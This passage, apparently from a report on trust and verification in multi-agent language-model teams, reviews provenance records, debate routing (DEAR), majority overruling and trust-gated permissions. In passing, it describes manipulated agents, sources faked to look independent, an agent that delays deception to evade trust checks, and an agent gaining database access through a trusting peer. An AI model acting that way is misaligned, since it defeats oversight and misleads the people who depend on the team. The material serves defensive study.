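| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53 | 62 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3-30B | 76 | 69 |

Only the first three of the twelve models tested made a large distinction. Spelling out the links isn't always enough, either. In a separate test on 30 badly sourced claims, GPT-4o-mini presented 22 as established when given a full map of the citations, but none when given a plain verdict on the kind of source behind each claim.

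An agent can also recognise that a claim is badly sourced and then fail to pass this on. When asked directly, GPT-4o identified 97 of 100 such claims as badly sourced. When it summarised the pages and then answered from its summary alone, it called 76 of the claims established. Attaching its own verdict to the summary reduced that number to 3.

A team can therefore have one capable model judge each claim's origin once and send the verdict along with the claim. When the verdicts were correct, four cheaper models together accepted none of 400 badly sourced claims and all 384 well-sourced ones. This costs much less than having every agent trace the sources, but the whole team then depends on one judge. The cheaper models followed wrong verdicts in 159 of 164 cases.

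Records of this kind also keep claims from changing as agents pass them on. In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Cao and Dou (2026) passed claims through five different small models in turn. The available evidence neither supported nor contradicted these claims. When each model passed on only text, 31 per cent of the claims still had the same meaning at the end, compared with 96 per cent when a record of the claim's source, evidence and status travelled with it. Cao and Dou didn't test which parts of the record mattered. The record doesn't verify a claim, so it preserves false claims just as well as true ones, but it does let a later reader see that nobody has found support for the claim.

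All of this is harder outside an experiment. The pages in LaunderBench always show which page cites which, but real pages often don't say where they got a claim. According to the 2026 survey *From Agent Traces to Trust*, reliably tracing information through rewording and messages between agents is an open problem. A manipulator can also publish two articles that don't cite each other, so that they appear to have independent origins.

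### Choosing who hears whom

In an ordinary debate, every agent reads every other agent's answer. Wu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Group Perspective Matters*, control who reads whom with a method called DEAR, which leaves the debating models unchanged. After each round, DEAR measures how similar the agents' conclusions and reasoning are, and a small trained network decides which peers each agent will read next. A second network adjusts how much randomness each agent uses in its next answer.

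Wu and colleagues trained the networks by rewarding correct final answers on one set of mathematics questions and one of science questions, then tested them on other sets as well. The table gives average results with Qwen3-8B as the debater. Text is measured in thousands of tokens (words or parts of words) per question.

| Method | Mathematics: accuracy | Mathematics: text | Other questions: accuracy | Other questions: text |
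|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote without debate | 65.2% | 4.5 | 68.2% | 3.0 |
| Ordinary debate | 65.3% | 33.5 | 65.5% | 24.3 |
| DEAR | 72.3% | 10.9 | 73.7% | 7.6 |

DEAR was more accurate than ordinary debate and used about a third as much text, though more than twice as much as a simple vote. It also beat ordinary debate when run with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. In tests that removed one part at a time, choosing which peers to read mattered most.

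The method needs training questions with known answers, which many teams don't have for their real work. It also relies only on how similar the agents' answers are, and similarity can be just as high when three agents share a false belief as when all three are right. None of the debaters in these experiments was trying to mislead the others, so the results don't show whether DEAR would isolate a manipulated agent or have more agents read its answers.

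### Overruling a majority

A team can review how a debate went before accepting the vote, instead of controlling the debate itself. *Minority Sentinel*, the method that He and colleagues propose, does this when three models remain split two to one. A set of decision trees, trained on debates with known answers, estimates whether the dissenter is right from 22 features of the debate, such as whether the dissenter introduced new arguments and how often the agents endorsed each other's reasoning.

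The method overruled 48 of 686 majorities, 39 of them correctly. This raised accuracy across all 1,754 questions by 1.7 points, when the largest possible gain was 10. It worked best on school mathematics, where all 11 of its changes were correct. It made only one change on a set of questions about what pronouns refer to.

Even this small gain may be an overestimate. He et al. chose how readily to overrule the majority separately for each set of questions, using the same questions on which they then measured the gain. The best single setting for all six sets, also chosen after seeing the results, gives a gain of 1.1 points. The method also relies partly on a language model, since GPT-4o supplies 8 of the 22 features, though removing them loses only 0.3 points.

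The method cannot help when the agents are unanimously wrong, and every wrong majority among Shu's code judges was unanimous by the end of their discussions. An attacker might also be able to exploit the method. One of its features is whether the dissenter kept its position throughout, which He and colleagues regard as a possible sign that the majority is wrong, but a manipulated agent that never changes its position shows the same sign.

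### Permissions that depend on trust

A team can also limit the harm a trusted agent can do. *Trust-Gated Capability Control*, a proposal from October 2026, scores each agent on five things: whether its facts are right, how it behaves, whether it keeps to its role, how it meets its social obligations, and how it meets its institutional obligations. The agent keeps a permission, such as the right to change a database, only while its overall score and any specific scores the permission requires stay above set thresholds.

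Each score comes from repeated checks. In the simulation, failures count three times as much as successes, so the score of an agent that passes 90 per cent of its checks settles at 0.9/(0.9 + 3 × 0.1), or 0.75. The score of one that passes 30 per cent settles at about 0.13. The overall score stays close to the lowest of the five, and a low score for facts also lowers the other four.

The central theorem is that good behaviour can't make up for unreliable facts. If the five scores have equal weight and the other settings match the simulation, an agent must lose any permission with a threshold of 0.55 once its score for facts falls below 0.42, however agreeable it is. This would protect the database in the earlier example, where an agent gained access through a peer that trusted it, as long as the checks detected that the agent's information had become unreliable.

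The proof assumes that informative checks of this kind exist for each of the five qualities. In practice, finding them is most of the problem. For example, an agent that waits before deceiving anyone gives the system no earlier failure to act on.

The simulation doesn't test this case. It follows a single imaginary agent, with no language model, whose chance of passing a factual check drops from about 90 to 30 per cent at a fixed moment. The system withdrew the agent's permission an average of 3.1 steps later. The formula suggests that this was fast because the agent had nearly lost its permission already. It had been through about 80 checks, so three more would typically lower its score for facts only from 0.75 to about 0.68. An honest agent could lose its permission just as easily after a few unlucky checks.

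### Checking where it pays

These measures bring back some of the work that trust was meant to save, and in Chen's escape game the model that checked most earned least. But some of them replace something that takes more work. Having agents answer independently and then vote takes much less text than a debate, and once one agent has judged where a claim came from, later agents don't have to trace it again. The extra work is hardest to justify when agents check every handover, so they should check only some.

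How much this saves depends on whether the team knows which agents make the most errors. Suppose that in a chain of ten agents, two have an error rate of 20 per cent and the other eight have 1.25 per cent, for an average of 5 per cent. Without checks, the chain is right 58 per cent of the time. Checks that catch half the errors raise this to 77 per cent if applied to all ten agents, and to 73 per cent if applied only to the two weak ones. Checking only the weak agents therefore gives four fifths of the benefit with a fifth of the checks. If all ten agents had the same error rate, checking two of them would give less than a fifth of the benefit.

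Under the rule for deferring or checking, high stakes can justify checking even a reliable agent. A check can also be justified when many agents depend on one source. In the generator example, looking at the manual once would have corrected all three agents' answers and the delivery plan. A team should therefore check a shared source directly, preferably with a checker that doesn't rely on that source.

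A change in a source is another reason to check it, because its record describes how it used to work. Agents that have learned to rely on records, as in Epistemic Context Learning, are especially likely to be misled by an outdated one. Mittal suggests that claims about an agent's reliability should expire after a set time, and that a new version of the underlying model should immediately invalidate the old evidence. At worst, a customer then has to run one extra test for each new combination of agent and task, and customers can share the results.

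Some changes go unannounced, and the only way to find them is to check occasionally, at unpredictable times. Suppose the driver's colleague has gone from being right 95 per cent of the time to 80 per cent without her knowing, and she checks one report in ten. Even if her checks never miss an error, she will catch her first one after about 50 reports on average, and by then she will have accepted about nine others. That may be acceptable if a mistake wastes a few minutes of her time. If a mistake could kill a patient, she needs to check every time.
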